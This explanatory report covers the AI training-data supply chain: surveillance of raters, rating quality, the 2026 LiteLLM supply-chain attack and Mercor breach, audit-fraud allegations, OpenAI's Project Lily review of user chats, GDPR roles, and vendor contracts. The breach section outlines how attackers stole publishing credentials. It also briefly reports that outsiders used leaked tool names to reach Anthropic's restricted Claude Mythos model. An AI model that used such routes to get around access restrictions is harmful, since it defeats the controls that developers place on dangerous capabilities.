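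Vendors face the same problem more sharply, because the tools they use to catch cheating also show that they control raters. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale in four European countries. It said that up to 19 trackers follow raters on Outlier and record their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. Scale called the claims unfounded and said raters consent to the tools, which it uses to verify identities, prevent fraud and ensure accurate pay, according to Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*.

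Scale's concern about fraud is reasonable. Spammers had overrun its Bulba project, and Veselovsky and colleagues used keystroke records to detect workers who copied from chatbots. But a company that records a rater's every keystroke will find it hard to persuade a California judge that the rater is free from its control. The company could avoid this contradiction by hiring its raters as employees, but that would cost more, and it would still need a lawful basis for the tracking.

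### Working conditions and the quality of ratings

The best-known voluntary standard comes from Partnership on AI, a coalition that includes OpenAI. Under its 2022 sourcing guidelines, developers should pay every worker above the local living wage, run a pilot before starting a project, choose workers suited to the task, give them tested instructions and communicate with them regularly. Most of these practices are also sensible quality control. A pilot might have shown that Bard's raters couldn't check a medical answer in three minutes, and regular communication would have given them more than a comments box for raising problems.

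No one enforces the guidelines. At a 2024 meeting organised by Partnership on AI and the research project Fairwork, AI companies and vendors agreed that pay should improve, according to Cook. No workers were present for the discussion of worker representation. In Nairobi, the Data Labelers Association, which has about 800 members, has planned its own code of conduct for the big platforms, AFP reported.

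Better pay doesn't automatically produce better work. In experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, published in 2009 as *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that people who earned more per task completed more tasks but didn't do them any better. The tasks were simple, such as putting pictures in order, so the results are weak evidence of whether a pharmacist would take more care at $100 an hour than at $50. Pay also affects who applies and who stays, which an experiment with workers already on the platform can't measure.

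The case for giving raters more time is stronger. Outlier offered some raters $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied the platform for the research group DiPLab. A rater who worked for 16 of those hours would have less than five minutes per task, so the bonus rewards skimming. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, contractors for Outlier and its competitors describe a rule that cuts pay when a task runs over, which also rewards skimming. These interviews show that raters had an incentive to rush, but they don't measure how many bad ratings resulted.

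Large differences in pay between countries can also encourage fraud among raters. Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for American doctors and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. The jobs differ, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found that platforms do pay much less in poorer countries. It also found a black market in European raters' accounts, so a developer that pays for a German lawyer's judgment may get the work of someone who bought the lawyer's login.

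A developer could measure the effect of working conditions by paying a vendor to give half its raters, chosen at random, twice as long per task with no loss of pay, then comparing the two groups on gold tasks. Higher wages need not be expensive. Doubling the $1.44 an hour that a junior worker at Sama could take home would have added less than 12% to OpenAI's hourly bill, before tax, if Sama had passed on all of the increase.

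## The Mercor data breach of 2026

Vendors also keep records on their raters and clients that are worth stealing. In March 2026 hackers broke into Mercor, and a gang later claimed to have its interview recordings, identity documents and internal messages. The attack began with a free piece of software that Mercor hadn't written, which a developer vetting Mercor might never have thought to ask about.

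### From a security scanner to Mercor

LiteLLM is an open-source program that connects applications to AI services from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Programmers typically download it millions of times a day, according to the security firm Snyk (cited in Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

LiteLLM's maker, BerriAI, used an automated system to build and publish new versions. The system ran a security scanner called Trivy, which attackers had tampered with. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run BerriAI, say this let the attackers in because every step of the process shared one environment, which also held the passwords for publishing LiteLLM. The altered scanner could therefore read those passwords. BerriAI also hadn't specified, or "pinned", the exact version of Trivy to use.

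On March 24, at 10:39 UTC, a malicious version of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install Python software. A second soon followed. PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Several news reports and lawsuits wrongly date the attack to March 27.

Security researchers blame a hacking group called TeamPCP. Its code searched each computer for passwords and for the keys to cloud accounts and databases, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The second version ran whenever Python started, even if nobody was using LiteLLM.

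Anyone who had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM or who waited a day before installing new releases was safe. BerriAI now plans to wait a day before installing new releases of the software it depends on. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, reports that the attack exposed more than 2,500 organisations.

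Hartman (2026) reports in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* that, according to the security company Wiz, TeamPCP tested stolen keys to see which still worked and was exploring victims' cloud accounts within 24 hours of that test. The intruders reportedly got into Mercor with a stolen login for Tailscale, a service that gives staff private access to a company's network.

### What Mercor confirmed and what the hackers claimed

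On March 31 Mercor confirmed a security incident linked to LiteLLM and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected. A spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, said the company had moved promptly to contain the problem and that outside experts were investigating. Mercor didn't answer Nolan's questions about what the hackers claimed to have.

Those claims came from Lapsus$, an extortion gang that researchers believe was working with TeamPCP. Lapsus$ said it had about four terabytes of Mercor's data: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents such as passports. The gang began auctioning the data, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

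Lapsus$ also published samples, which appeared to include messages from Mercor's internal Slack and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI. The samples suggest that the gang had some real data, but they don't establish how much. Someone auctioning stolen data has a reason to exaggerate, and Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* gives the gang's claim as only "hundreds of gigabytes". Lawsuits repeat the four-terabyte figure but take it from public reporting, so they don't independently confirm it.

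### What a vendor's files reveal

Suppose a thief finds a rubric for grading answers about warfarin, along with 400 prompts and the model's score on each. A competitor that bought those files could see that the model still misses drug interactions, which mistakes the developer considers worst, and how the developer is trying to correct them. It could also copy the rubric instead of developing its own by trial and error. It could learn much less by questioning the finished model.

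The secrets that may have leaked include data selection criteria, labelling protocols and training strategies, according to The Next Web, citing Wired. Because Mercor works for several competing developers, one break-in could expose all of them. Mercor's help pages mention Slack among the tools its projects can use, according to TechInformed, so stolen Slack messages could well contain discussions of clients' work.

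Scale AI had already sued Mercor over such files in September 2025, alleging that a Scale employee had stolen documents while being recruited by Mercor.

Even minor details may be useful to an intruder. The security company Halborn (2026) writes that the stolen data showed how Anthropic names its tools, and that outsiders used this to access Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. This is one company's account and needs better confirmation.

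A leak can also make later feedback worse. If the stolen files include gold tasks and their answers, a careless rater could buy them and pass every check, so the developer would have to write new tasks. Reports of the Mercor breach describe only theft, but an intruder could also change ratings, much as in the experiment where someone took control of the rating platform.

### Meta paused and OpenAI didn't

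Meta stopped all its work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated. OpenAI looked into whether its training data had leaked but kept its projects running, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Anthropic declined to comment.

Both responses are defensible. Pausing protects only the files a client would have sent next, since nobody can recall the ones already stolen. If Mercor had fixed the security flaw, as it said, OpenAI had little to gain by leaving. But pausing also gives the client a way to press for answers, because the vendor isn't paid until it provides them.

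Meta could probably afford to wait more easily than OpenAI could, because it owned nearly half of Scale AI, one of Mercor's competitors.

### The lawsuits

Raters began suing within a day of Mercor's announcement. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to *USA* (Bindley, 2026), an extract from a Wall Street Journal article. The trade site ComplianceHub.Wiki describes several early suits, and the law firm Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* describes a later one that the firm brought.

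| Case | Date in 2026 | Defendants | Main claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gill | April 1 | Mercor | Mercor lacked basic protections, exposing more than 40,000 people |
| Esson | April 1 | Mercor | Mercor failed to protect personal details that a rater had submitted on a tax form with each new job |
| White and Beltran | April 5 (amended complaint) | Mercor, Delve, BerriAI and up to ten unnamed AI companies | Weak security, false security certificates, and the sale of data captured from raters' screens |
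| Ananthula | April 21 | Mercor and others | Mercor built up profiles of raters, including background checks, and failed to secure them |

Lisa Gill says Mercor didn't require a second proof of identity at login, encrypt sensitive data, limit who could see it, watch for suspicious activity or change passwords regularly. If a stolen Tailscale login was enough to get in, that would support her first claim, because a second proof of identity might have stopped an intruder who had only a password. But Mercor has not confirmed how the hackers entered, and some kinds of stolen key work without a second proof of identity.

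In a case separate from the Texas misclassification suit, White and Beltran object to Insightful, the program that takes screenshots while raters work. They argue that Mercor's contracts forbade raters to disclose their other employers' secrets, while its software could capture them from a rater's screen. They also allege that Mercor supplied such material to AI developers for training, and their complaint leaves room to name those developers later. If this is true, the developers have trained on other companies' confidential documents, perhaps without knowing it.

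A hacker can steal any screenshot that a vendor stores. A vendor could reduce that risk by deleting screenshots once it has accepted and paid for the work. It could also delete passport scans after checking them, unless the law requires it to keep them.

Mercor told the Wall Street Journal that it strongly disputes the "speculative claims in these lawsuits" and complies with all relevant laws, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). When ComplianceHub.Wiki reviewed the first cases in the spring, no court had found any defendant liable. The site expected the California cases to be combined but thought the Texas case might proceed separately.

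Another law firm, Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe, said in its *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026) on April 9 that Mercor had not reported the attack to state attorneys general and may have broken the law. The firm was looking for clients, and companies often need a few weeks to work out whose data they have lost. Still, raters can't freeze their credit or watch for fraud until they know what the thieves have.

Even if the raters win, they may not receive much. A survey of settlements between 2018 and 2021, cited by ComplianceHub.Wiki, found that data breach cases typically paid $1 to $5 per person. At $5 each, 40,000 people would receive $200,000 in total, which Mercor now bills its clients in a little over half an hour. Stolen passports and recordings of people's faces could justify far larger sums, but even $1,000 each would equal about five days of billing.

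The developers whose plans may have leaked would more likely turn to their contracts with Mercor, including any indemnity for breaches.

### LiteLLM's security certificates

Before the attack, BerriAI displayed two common security credentials. One was certification to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The other was a SOC 2 report, often loosely called a certificate, in which an outside accountant gives an opinion on a company's safeguards.

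A SOC 2 auditor checks, among other things, who can access sensitive data, how the company approves software changes and what it does after a break-in. A Type 1 report covers whether the safeguards were well designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

The audited company pays for the audit, and often pays a second firm to collect the evidence. BerriAI used a start-up called Delve. By March 19, five days before the attack on LiteLLM, an anonymous writer had accused Delve of faking compliance on a large scale. DeepDelver (2026) alleged that Delve invented evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions and used audit firms that approved whatever they received. White and Beltran's complaint cites at least 494 fabricated reports, as well as records of board meetings that never took place.

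According to Inc., Delve denies the accusations and says the reports resemble each other because they follow standard templates. Templates could explain identical descriptions of a safeguard, but not a record of a meeting that nobody held, if the plaintiffs can prove such a record exists. The commentator Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, had not verified the claims but found them specific enough to take seriously.

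After the attack, BerriAI dropped Delve and said it would seek new certificates through a competitor, Vanta. White and Beltran treat this as an implicit admission that the old certificates were inadequate. The switch is weak evidence of that, because any company might leave a supplier accused of fraud just to reassure its customers.

Mercor itself was not a Delve customer. To check this part of the chain, a developer would have had to ask Mercor which software it used, then BerriAI who had certified LiteLLM, and then Delve who had done the audits. That is well past the one or two steps that Cobbe and colleagues think companies can usually see.

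Price competition also makes careful audits less likely. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, Delve reportedly cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 and included ISO 27001 and a test for security holes. Vanta sells a SOC 2 package for about $5,000. A start-up often buys an audit report because a large customer asked for it and wants a quick pass, but the customer bears much of the risk if the audit was poor. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that a company that relied on a flawed certificate may also face legal liability.

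It's unclear whether an honest audit would have prevented the attack. A good auditor might have asked why a scanner could read the passwords for publishing LiteLLM. But attackers got in again on October 21, even though BerriAI had hired outside security experts in March, separated the steps of its publishing system and begun signing new releases so that users could check where they came from. This time BerriAI's own system built, signed and published a version containing code to steal passwords, according to LiteLLM (2026), so the signature correctly identified where the malicious file came from.

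### Why SOC 2 doesn't cover the quality of ratings

A SOC 2 report from Mercor could give a developer some assurance about Mercor's access controls. Good controls make it harder for an outsider to read the developer's rubrics or reverse its ratings, but they don't stop a rater with a valid account from choosing answers at random.

The spammers on Scale's Bulba project had such accounts. An auditor could have confirmed that Scale encrypted and backed up their submissions and removed their access when they left, even though the submissions were gibberish. The audit wouldn't require a pharmacist to reread the answers about warfarin, or anyone to consider whether Google's guidelines made sense.

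A company can ask its auditor to cover processing integrity, an optional subject that concerns whether a system handles data completely and accurately. For a vendor, the audit might show that when a rater clicked on answer B, the client received B, but it would not show that B was the better answer.

ComplianceHub.Wiki advises customers to read the full audit report, check the auditor's credentials, and ask which safeguards the auditor tested and over what period. This is sensible advice for security, but checking the quality of ratings requires different records. An auditor could contact universities about a sample of raters' degrees, compare the time raters spent with the time the task needed, and have independent experts redo some of the work. The developer should probably choose and pay the auditor, because the developer has more reason than the vendor to want faults found.

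### How much the breach cost Mercor

Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at a $20 billion valuation, twice its value before the breach, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said annualized gross revenue had reached $3 billion, with $250 million in the latest month. Foody said Mercor had more than 100 customers, over twice as many as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026). Before the breach, the company was reportedly on course for just over $1 billion in annual revenue.

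Based on these figures, Mercor kept growing very fast after the breach. The figures come from the company and describe gross revenue, most of which goes to contractors, but investors with access to its accounts were willing to pay twice the old price.

Losing Meta may still have hurt Mercor. The headline on Dina's July article says the breach "cost it Meta", and the article names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. A month earlier, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) still listed Meta among the companies whose models Mercor's workers train. Neither article establishes whether Meta returned as a customer.

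If Meta had provided 10% of Mercor's $1 billion in annual billing, losing that business would have reduced billing by $100 million a year, of which Mercor would otherwise have kept $30–40 million after paying raters. By November, Mercor had added about $2 billion in annual billing, twenty times that hypothetical loss.

Mercor may also have quickly found other work to replace Meta's. Expert raters are scarce, so a doctor who had been writing medical questions for Meta could soon be writing them for another client. The loss would be more serious if other clients already had enough raters, or if Meta had wanted specialists whom nobody else needed.

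The evidence therefore suggests that the breach has done Mercor little harm so far. Meta's pause did hurt, but rapid growth hid the loss, which a smaller vendor might not have survived. Clients may also have privately demanded lower prices or stricter security terms, and large awards in the lawsuits could add to the harm.

Clients left Scale after Meta bought a stake in it, but OpenAI stayed with Mercor after hackers broke into Mercor's systems. Both events were public, so visibility alone can't explain the difference. Clients who left Scale feared that a competitor would keep learning their plans for as long as they stayed, while Mercor could at least promise that its leak was over.

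Mercor now sells its services to ordinary businesses as well as AI developers. If hackers get in again, they could find the plans of many more companies than in March.

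## Users' chats in raters' hands: OpenAI's Project Lily

In September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media revealed that OpenAI was paying hundreds of raters to read real ChatGPT chats, under the codename Project Lily. Some of the raters had signed up to work for Mercor, which stored their passports and interviews. The users whose private conversations they read may never have heard of the company.

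### How raters score a chat

Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026) drew on instruction guides, Slack channels and real prompts. Crossing Hurdles recruited some of the raters and Mercor handled their pay, according to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which relays 404 Media's findings. One rater reported earning more than $50 an hour.

A rater picks a task from a dashboard and sees a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation. A "user memories summary" may appear above it, describing what the person has used ChatGPT for and sometimes where they may live. The rater summarises what the user seems to want, then scores several ChatGPT answers from one to seven and criticises them.

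The guides ask for answers that are helpful, accurate, clear and "appropriately warm". Raters mark down flattery, emojis, "AI-speak" and claims to human experience, such as "I know what that's like". OpenAI has a pressing reason to reduce flattery, because several lawsuits allege that an overly flattering model, GPT-4o, contributed to users' suicides.

Raters flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade factual accuracy, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. A rater with no medical training could therefore give six points to a warm, concise answer that wrongly calls ibuprofen safe with warfarin, and four to a correct but long-winded one. OpenAI probably has other people check facts, but, like Google, it would have to keep their judgments separate from the style scores.

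The rater who spoke to 404 Media called the work "very rote" and complained that the guidelines kept changing and sometimes contradicted each other. A new guideline does little harm if it only makes raters stricter, because two answers that scored six and four might now score five and three, which leaves the gap between them the same. Changing what counts as good is worse. If raters reward warmth on Monday and penalise it on Tuesday, a reward model trained on both days' scores may learn nothing useful about warmth. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have been correcting guidelines that didn't work.

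### What the privacy filter misses

Raters don't see usernames. OpenAI also runs each chat through a model called Privacy Filter, which is meant to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and other personal details before a rater sees the chat. OpenAI says on its website that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous private references, and can remove too much or too little when it has little context. The guides tell raters to escalate tasks that contain personal information, which they can do only after they have seen it.

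Suppose a user writes, "Dad was harbour master here until his stroke, and now he takes warfarin." The sentence contains no name, address or number. But if the memories summary names a small port, anyone from the town could work out who the father is.

Removing more would protect the family better but could make the ratings worse. A rater who can't see the word "warfarin" can't tell that an answer recommending ibuprofen is dangerous. If the user mentioned warfarin a month ago and now asks only about a sore knee, the summary may be the rater's only clue to the danger, but it also tells a stranger about the father's illness.

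OpenAI's published warnings don't include a failure rate for Project Lily, but at this scale even a very good filter would let many identifying details through. To take invented figures, if 500 raters each read six chats an hour for 30 hours a week, they would read about 4.5 million in a 50-week year. If one in five contained an identifying detail and the filter missed 2% of those, raters would see 18,000 identifiable chats. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so on these figures at most one in 200 would have a chat read in a year.

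A filter also can't control what happens after a chat appears on a rater's screen. Cox saw several real prompts, so someone with access must have shown users' chats to an outsider. Cox didn't quote them. A source who wants to expose a project is very different from a blackmailer, but either could photograph a screen that shows a user's chat.

### What OpenAI tells users

In some of the chats Cox saw, users had asked ChatGPT to keep the contents to itself. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI had told users that people might read their chats, the company didn't answer directly. After publication, it pointed to a page stating that humans may review content to "improve model performance".

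Tom's Hardware found that this notice was at least two years old, so OpenAI had disclosed the practice, though in a place few users were likely to look. Elsewhere on its website, OpenAI mainly mentioned human review when discussing safety concerns and rule violations. After the report, it revised its help page on opting out, but the new text doesn't mention human readers.

OpenAI makes chats on its Free, Plus and Pro plans available for this review unless the user turns off a setting. The setting is off by default for Enterprise, Business and Education accounts. Turning the setting off doesn't withdraw earlier chats. Tom's Hardware warns that deleting a chat may not withdraw it either if OpenAI has already put an anonymised copy in a dataset.

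Two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI on September 16, two days after the report. They allege that the company misled them about the privacy of their chats and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). The case is a proposed class action, so the two can represent other users only if a judge approves the class. No ruling was known as of early December.

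OpenAI could cite its old notice as a defense, and the plaintiffs could reply that hardly anyone would have found it. The plaintiffs may also have trouble showing that a rater read their own chats, because they would probably need OpenAI's internal records to do so.

### Meta, Anthropic and Google

Other developers also let raters read chats. Fortune (2025) reported that contractors had come across private information that Facebook users had shared with Meta's chatbots. Meta replied that it limits the personal information contractors see and instructs them how to handle it, but that they may see certain personal information on projects to personalise its AI.

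When personal details reach a Project Lily rater, a filter has usually missed them, whereas Meta lets some through on purpose. Meta's reason is understandable, since a rater can't judge whether an answer suits a particular person without knowing something about them, and a better filter wouldn't solve that problem.

Anthropic told 404 Media that people review chats only from users who have turned on the "Help improve our AI models" setting. It removes account identifiers before the review, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). International Business Times Australia contrasts Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's default, but Tom's Hardware writes that such settings are on by default in every consumer chatbot it can think of. If Anthropic's is too, the difference matters little to users who accept the defaults.

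Google is the most direct about human review, stating on its Gemini privacy page that "humans may review some saved chats". Any developer could put that sentence next to the box where users type.

### Controllers and processors

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) divides responsibility between controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf and follow its instructions. A company's role depends on what it does, whatever its contract calls it.

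OpenAI is almost certainly the controller of the chats in Project Lily, because it collects them, decided to use them to improve ChatGPT and chose the filter. Mercor looks like a processor if it handles the chats only on OpenAI's instructions. If it kept some to build a dataset for another client, it would become the controller for that use and would need its own legal basis.

| | Controller (OpenAI) | Processor (probably Mercor) |
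|---|---|---|
| Use of the chats | Needs a legal basis for showing them to raters | Follows OpenAI's documented instructions |
| Users' rights | Informs users and answers their requests | Helps OpenAI answer requests |
| Choice of suppliers | Must choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees | Needs OpenAI's permission to bring in another processor |
| Data breach | Reports it to the regulator within 72 hours, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Tells OpenAI without undue delay |
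| Compensation | Liable for harm from unlawful processing | Liable if it breaks a processor's own duties or OpenAI's lawful instructions |

If both companies are responsible for the same harm, the user can claim the full amount from either, and the company that pays can recover the other's share. The user doesn't have to work out which company made the decisive mistake. This helps in a supply chain where outsiders can rarely see who did what.

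The GDPR also requires a controller's contract with its processor to let the controller audit the processor. If European users' chats are in the project, OpenAI can insist on inspecting how Mercor stores them and who opens them. But this right concerns personal data, so it wouldn't entitle OpenAI to check whether raters had applied the guidelines well.

### The duty to inform: EDPS v SRB

In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice rejected an argument similar to one OpenAI might make, that it needn't tell users raters will read their chats because a filtered chat no longer identifies anyone.

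The case arose from the collapse of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It replaced the commenters' names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, which couldn't match the codes to names. The SRB's privacy notice hadn't mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions' use of personal data, decided that it should have.

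The court accepted that coded comments may not count as personal data for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify who wrote them. But the SRB could identify the commenters, so it had to inform them when it collected their comments, before any transfer. That duty applied whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

Constantin applies this reasoning to Project Lily. OpenAI knows which account a chat comes from when it collects the chat, so what it had to tell the user beforehand doesn't depend on whether a rater in North America could identify them. OpenAI would still have to inform the user even if a filter perfectly hid their identity from the rater.

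The judgment doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the law. It concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, although the relevant rules closely match the GDPR's. Constantin, not a court, linked the judgment to Project Lily. A privacy notice can also describe recipients by category, so OpenAI might not have to name Mercor.

Much of the case would depend on how OpenAI worded its notices and where it placed them. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) directs users in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland to a separate version. A European regulator would start with that version and ask whether an ordinary user could easily find and understand what it discloses about people reading users' chats.

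### Can vendors check raters without spying on them?

Raters have privacy rights too, and a vendor that decides how to monitor them is normally the controller of the resulting data. noyb's October 2026 complaints against Scale AI will test how far such monitoring can go. Scale bases its denial on raters' consent and its need to prevent fraud and pay people correctly.

The GDPR protects raters whether they are employees or contractors, so the regulators can decide these complaints without settling the dispute over who employs the raters.

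Consent is probably Scale's weaker defence. Under the GDPR, people must be free to refuse, and a rater who must accept the trackers to get work has little real choice. Scale could instead rely on its legitimate interest in preventing fraud. It would then have to show that the tracking is necessary for that purpose and that raters' interests don't outweigh its own. Recording when a rater opens and submits a task clearly helps to calculate pay, but it is harder to justify recording every mouse movement on that ground.

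Vendors do have to deal with raters who use AI to do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors had lost their jobs for doing so. One worker said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. Some OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 raters. Mercor's time-tracking software is meant partly to stop raters from using AI, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*.

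These checks also matter to ChatGPT's users. A rater who pasted a Project Lily chat into another company's chatbot to draft a critique would be sharing a stranger's private conversation with that company. None of the reports describes this happening, but the ban on using AI helps prevent it.

The guidelines forbid reviewers, who audit other raters' work, from using AI detectors because the tools are unreliable. Reviewers instead look for an overall pattern of signs such as repetitive phrasing, heavy use of dashes and unusually fast work. They must not tell raters what made them suspicious, because raters could then hide it better. This makes sense against cheats, but it leaves an honest rater with a repetitive style unable to answer the accusation. Some monitoring can also protect raters, because a record of how they wrote the text could clear them.

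A keystroke log would not reveal other kinds of bad work. A contractor who had trained models for several companies told 404 Media that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. In the log, each choice would look like an ordinary click. Gold tasks would be far more likely to expose this rater and require no personal data beyond the rater's answers.

For most of the vendors' worries, a less intrusive check exists, though each has gaps.

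| Worry | Less intrusive check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else is using the account | Identity checks at login and at random times | A helper sitting next to the rater |
| The rater is billing for idle time | Times when the rater opens and submits each task | A rater who leaves a task open |
| The rater is copying from a chatbot | Blocking copy and paste | Text retyped from a second screen |
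| The rater is choosing carelessly or maliciously | Gold tasks and rechecks | Occasional bad choices |

Keystroke records are most likely to be necessary for detecting retyped text, since someone copying from a screen may type more steadily than someone composing an answer. A vendor could limit the records to written tasks, warn raters in advance and delete them once it has accepted the work and the time for disputes has passed. Deleting the records would leave less to steal in a breach like Mercor's, which allegedly exposed facial biometric data, according to the security news site teiss.

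The same test could apply to recruitment. Bianet describes AI interviewers that use the pace and clarity of candidates' speech to assess how logically they think. A vendor that wants to know whether a candidate understands drug interactions could ask about them and check the candidate's degree, so it would struggle to explain why it needs the speech analysis.

Vendors can therefore do most verification while respecting raters' privacy, but constantly tracking every rater is hard to defend unless simpler checks have failed. A developer that demands proof that no rater used AI, but pays too little for gold tasks and rechecks, pushes its vendor towards surveillance. If the developer also helps decide which trackers the vendor installs and what they are for, it could become a joint controller and share legal responsibility for them.

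## What contracts between developers and vendors say

A developer's GDPR right to audit its vendor covers only personal data. The developer has to negotiate any right to check the raters' work or to get its money back if the ratings are bad.

The outcome of these negotiations is nearly always secret. Scale AI and Appen even class their standard agreements as confidential information.

### The contracts that are public

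Scale AI's *Scale Main Services Agreement* (2024) applies to customers that haven't signed a separate contract. Google and OpenAI very probably had separate contracts. Appen's *Master Services Agreement* (2021) is a blank template on a UK government procurement site, with a confidentiality notice on every page. The Dutch vendor Toloka publishes a *Self-Service Agreement* (2025) for buyers and a separate contract for raters, the *Toloka platform Terms of Use* (2026).

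Anthropic wrote its *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) as a buyer. The agreement covers many kinds of suppliers, but it has a clause on crowd work, so Anthropic evidently had data vendors in mind.

These are all opening offers, and each favours the company that drafted it. A client as large as Google is unlikely to have accepted Scale's click-through terms. Large contracts probably fall between Scale's terms and Anthropic's.

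Stock-market filings are another possible source, because public companies must disclose their main risks. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and an amended version a week later listed $895.4 billion in contractual obligations, according to the National Law Review (2026). The disclosed risks include uncertainty over how Anthropic will protect itself from liability for harm its models cause, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted on the blog thezvi.

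That total probably reveals little about raters, because it consists of leases and purchase commitments, and a contract on Anthropic's standard terms commits the company to very little. Anthropic can end a supplier's contract "for convenience" and pay only for the work done so far. The vendor and its raters carry the risk that the work will suddenly stop, as it did for Scale's raters when Google left.

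### Specification, acceptance and rework

Most of a buyer's later rights depend on the specification, which describes what the vendor must deliver. Under Anthropic's terms, the supplier guarantees that its work will meet the specification and that its staff have "the requisite skills, experience, and qualifications". If an order requires ratings by licensed pharmacists, ratings by anyone else break the contract, but if it requires only "qualified raters", the two sides can argue about who qualifies.

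Anthropic also makes the supplier responsible for "staffing, instructing, and managing" its workers. This helps Anthropic show that it isn't their employer, but it leaves the vendor to write instructions that Anthropic may never see. Surge's list of permitted websites for Claude is the kind of document a vendor might write under such a clause. Toloka's *Special Terms*, by contrast, require self-service buyers to write the task instructions "without the intervention of Toloka", so the buyers carry the risk of a bad guideline.

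Acceptance is the buyer's formal agreement that the work is good enough. Appen's customers have five business days to request changes, and silence counts as acceptance. Making "productive use" of the data also counts, so a developer that starts training on the second day has accepted the batch. Four reviewers would need all five days to do enough rechecks to detect the reversed ratings in the earlier example. For projects that Toloka manages, acceptance is "automatic".

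Anthropic's terms set no deadline for inspection, and Anthropic pays only for work it has accepted. The vendor therefore carries the risk of a hidden fault for longer.

After acceptance, the buyer has to rely on a warranty, the vendor's promise about the quality of its work. Appen promises for 90 days that its services meet "generally accepted industry standards". If they don't, it will redo the work or, if it can't, refund the fee for the faulty part. The clause doesn't specify an error rate, so Appen could argue that some wrong ratings are normal.

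Scale provides its output "as is" and doesn't guarantee its accuracy. Scale AI's *Master Software and Services Agreement* (2022) contained the same disclaimer. For on-demand tasks, Scale AI's *Legacy Scale Product Terms* (2023) went further, stating that Scale "cannot control the quality" of the results and was not responsible for what remote workers did. Those terms applied from January 2023 to February 2024, which was most of the time that spammers were flooding the Bulba project, though Google probably had its own contract. Scale AI's *Scale Product Terms* (2025) no longer contains the clause, but the general disclaimer covers much of what it did.

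On Toloka's self-service platform, the warranty comes from the "seller", who may be an individual rater or a subcontractor. The buyer can enforce the warranty against the seller but "may not contact the Seller directly to request rework". If 100 raters worked on a $20,000 project, a dissatisfied developer could in theory bring 100 claims for about $200 each.

Under the raters' own contract, they "bear the financial risk" of their services, so if Toloka or its customer rejects a task, the rater may get a chance to redo it, but without extra pay. Raters get part of the fee if part of the work is usable.

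### Ownership and other clients

Anthropic owns everything a supplier creates for it. Scale's customers also own the work it produces for them, but Scale may use that work, and the materials customers send, to improve its own products and machine learning models. A competitor of Meta would have had good reason to strike out that permission after Meta bought its stake in Scale.

Appen's default terms are less favourable to the buyer. Unless the order labels the work "Assigned Deliverables", Appen owns it and the customer only gets a licence to use it. Even when the customer owns the work, Appen keeps a right to distribute it. If a developer overlooks the label, Appen may be free to supply the same ratings to a competitor, as long as it doesn't reveal the developer's confidential information.

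Appen also reserves the right to do similar work for a customer's direct competitors, but Anthropic's suppliers must guarantee that they have "no actual or potential conflicts of interest". Surge and Mercor both work for Anthropic's competitors and would struggle to sign that as written, so they have presumably negotiated a narrower guarantee. A more practical clause forbids suppliers from sharing Anthropic's confidential information with other makers of large language models without its consent.

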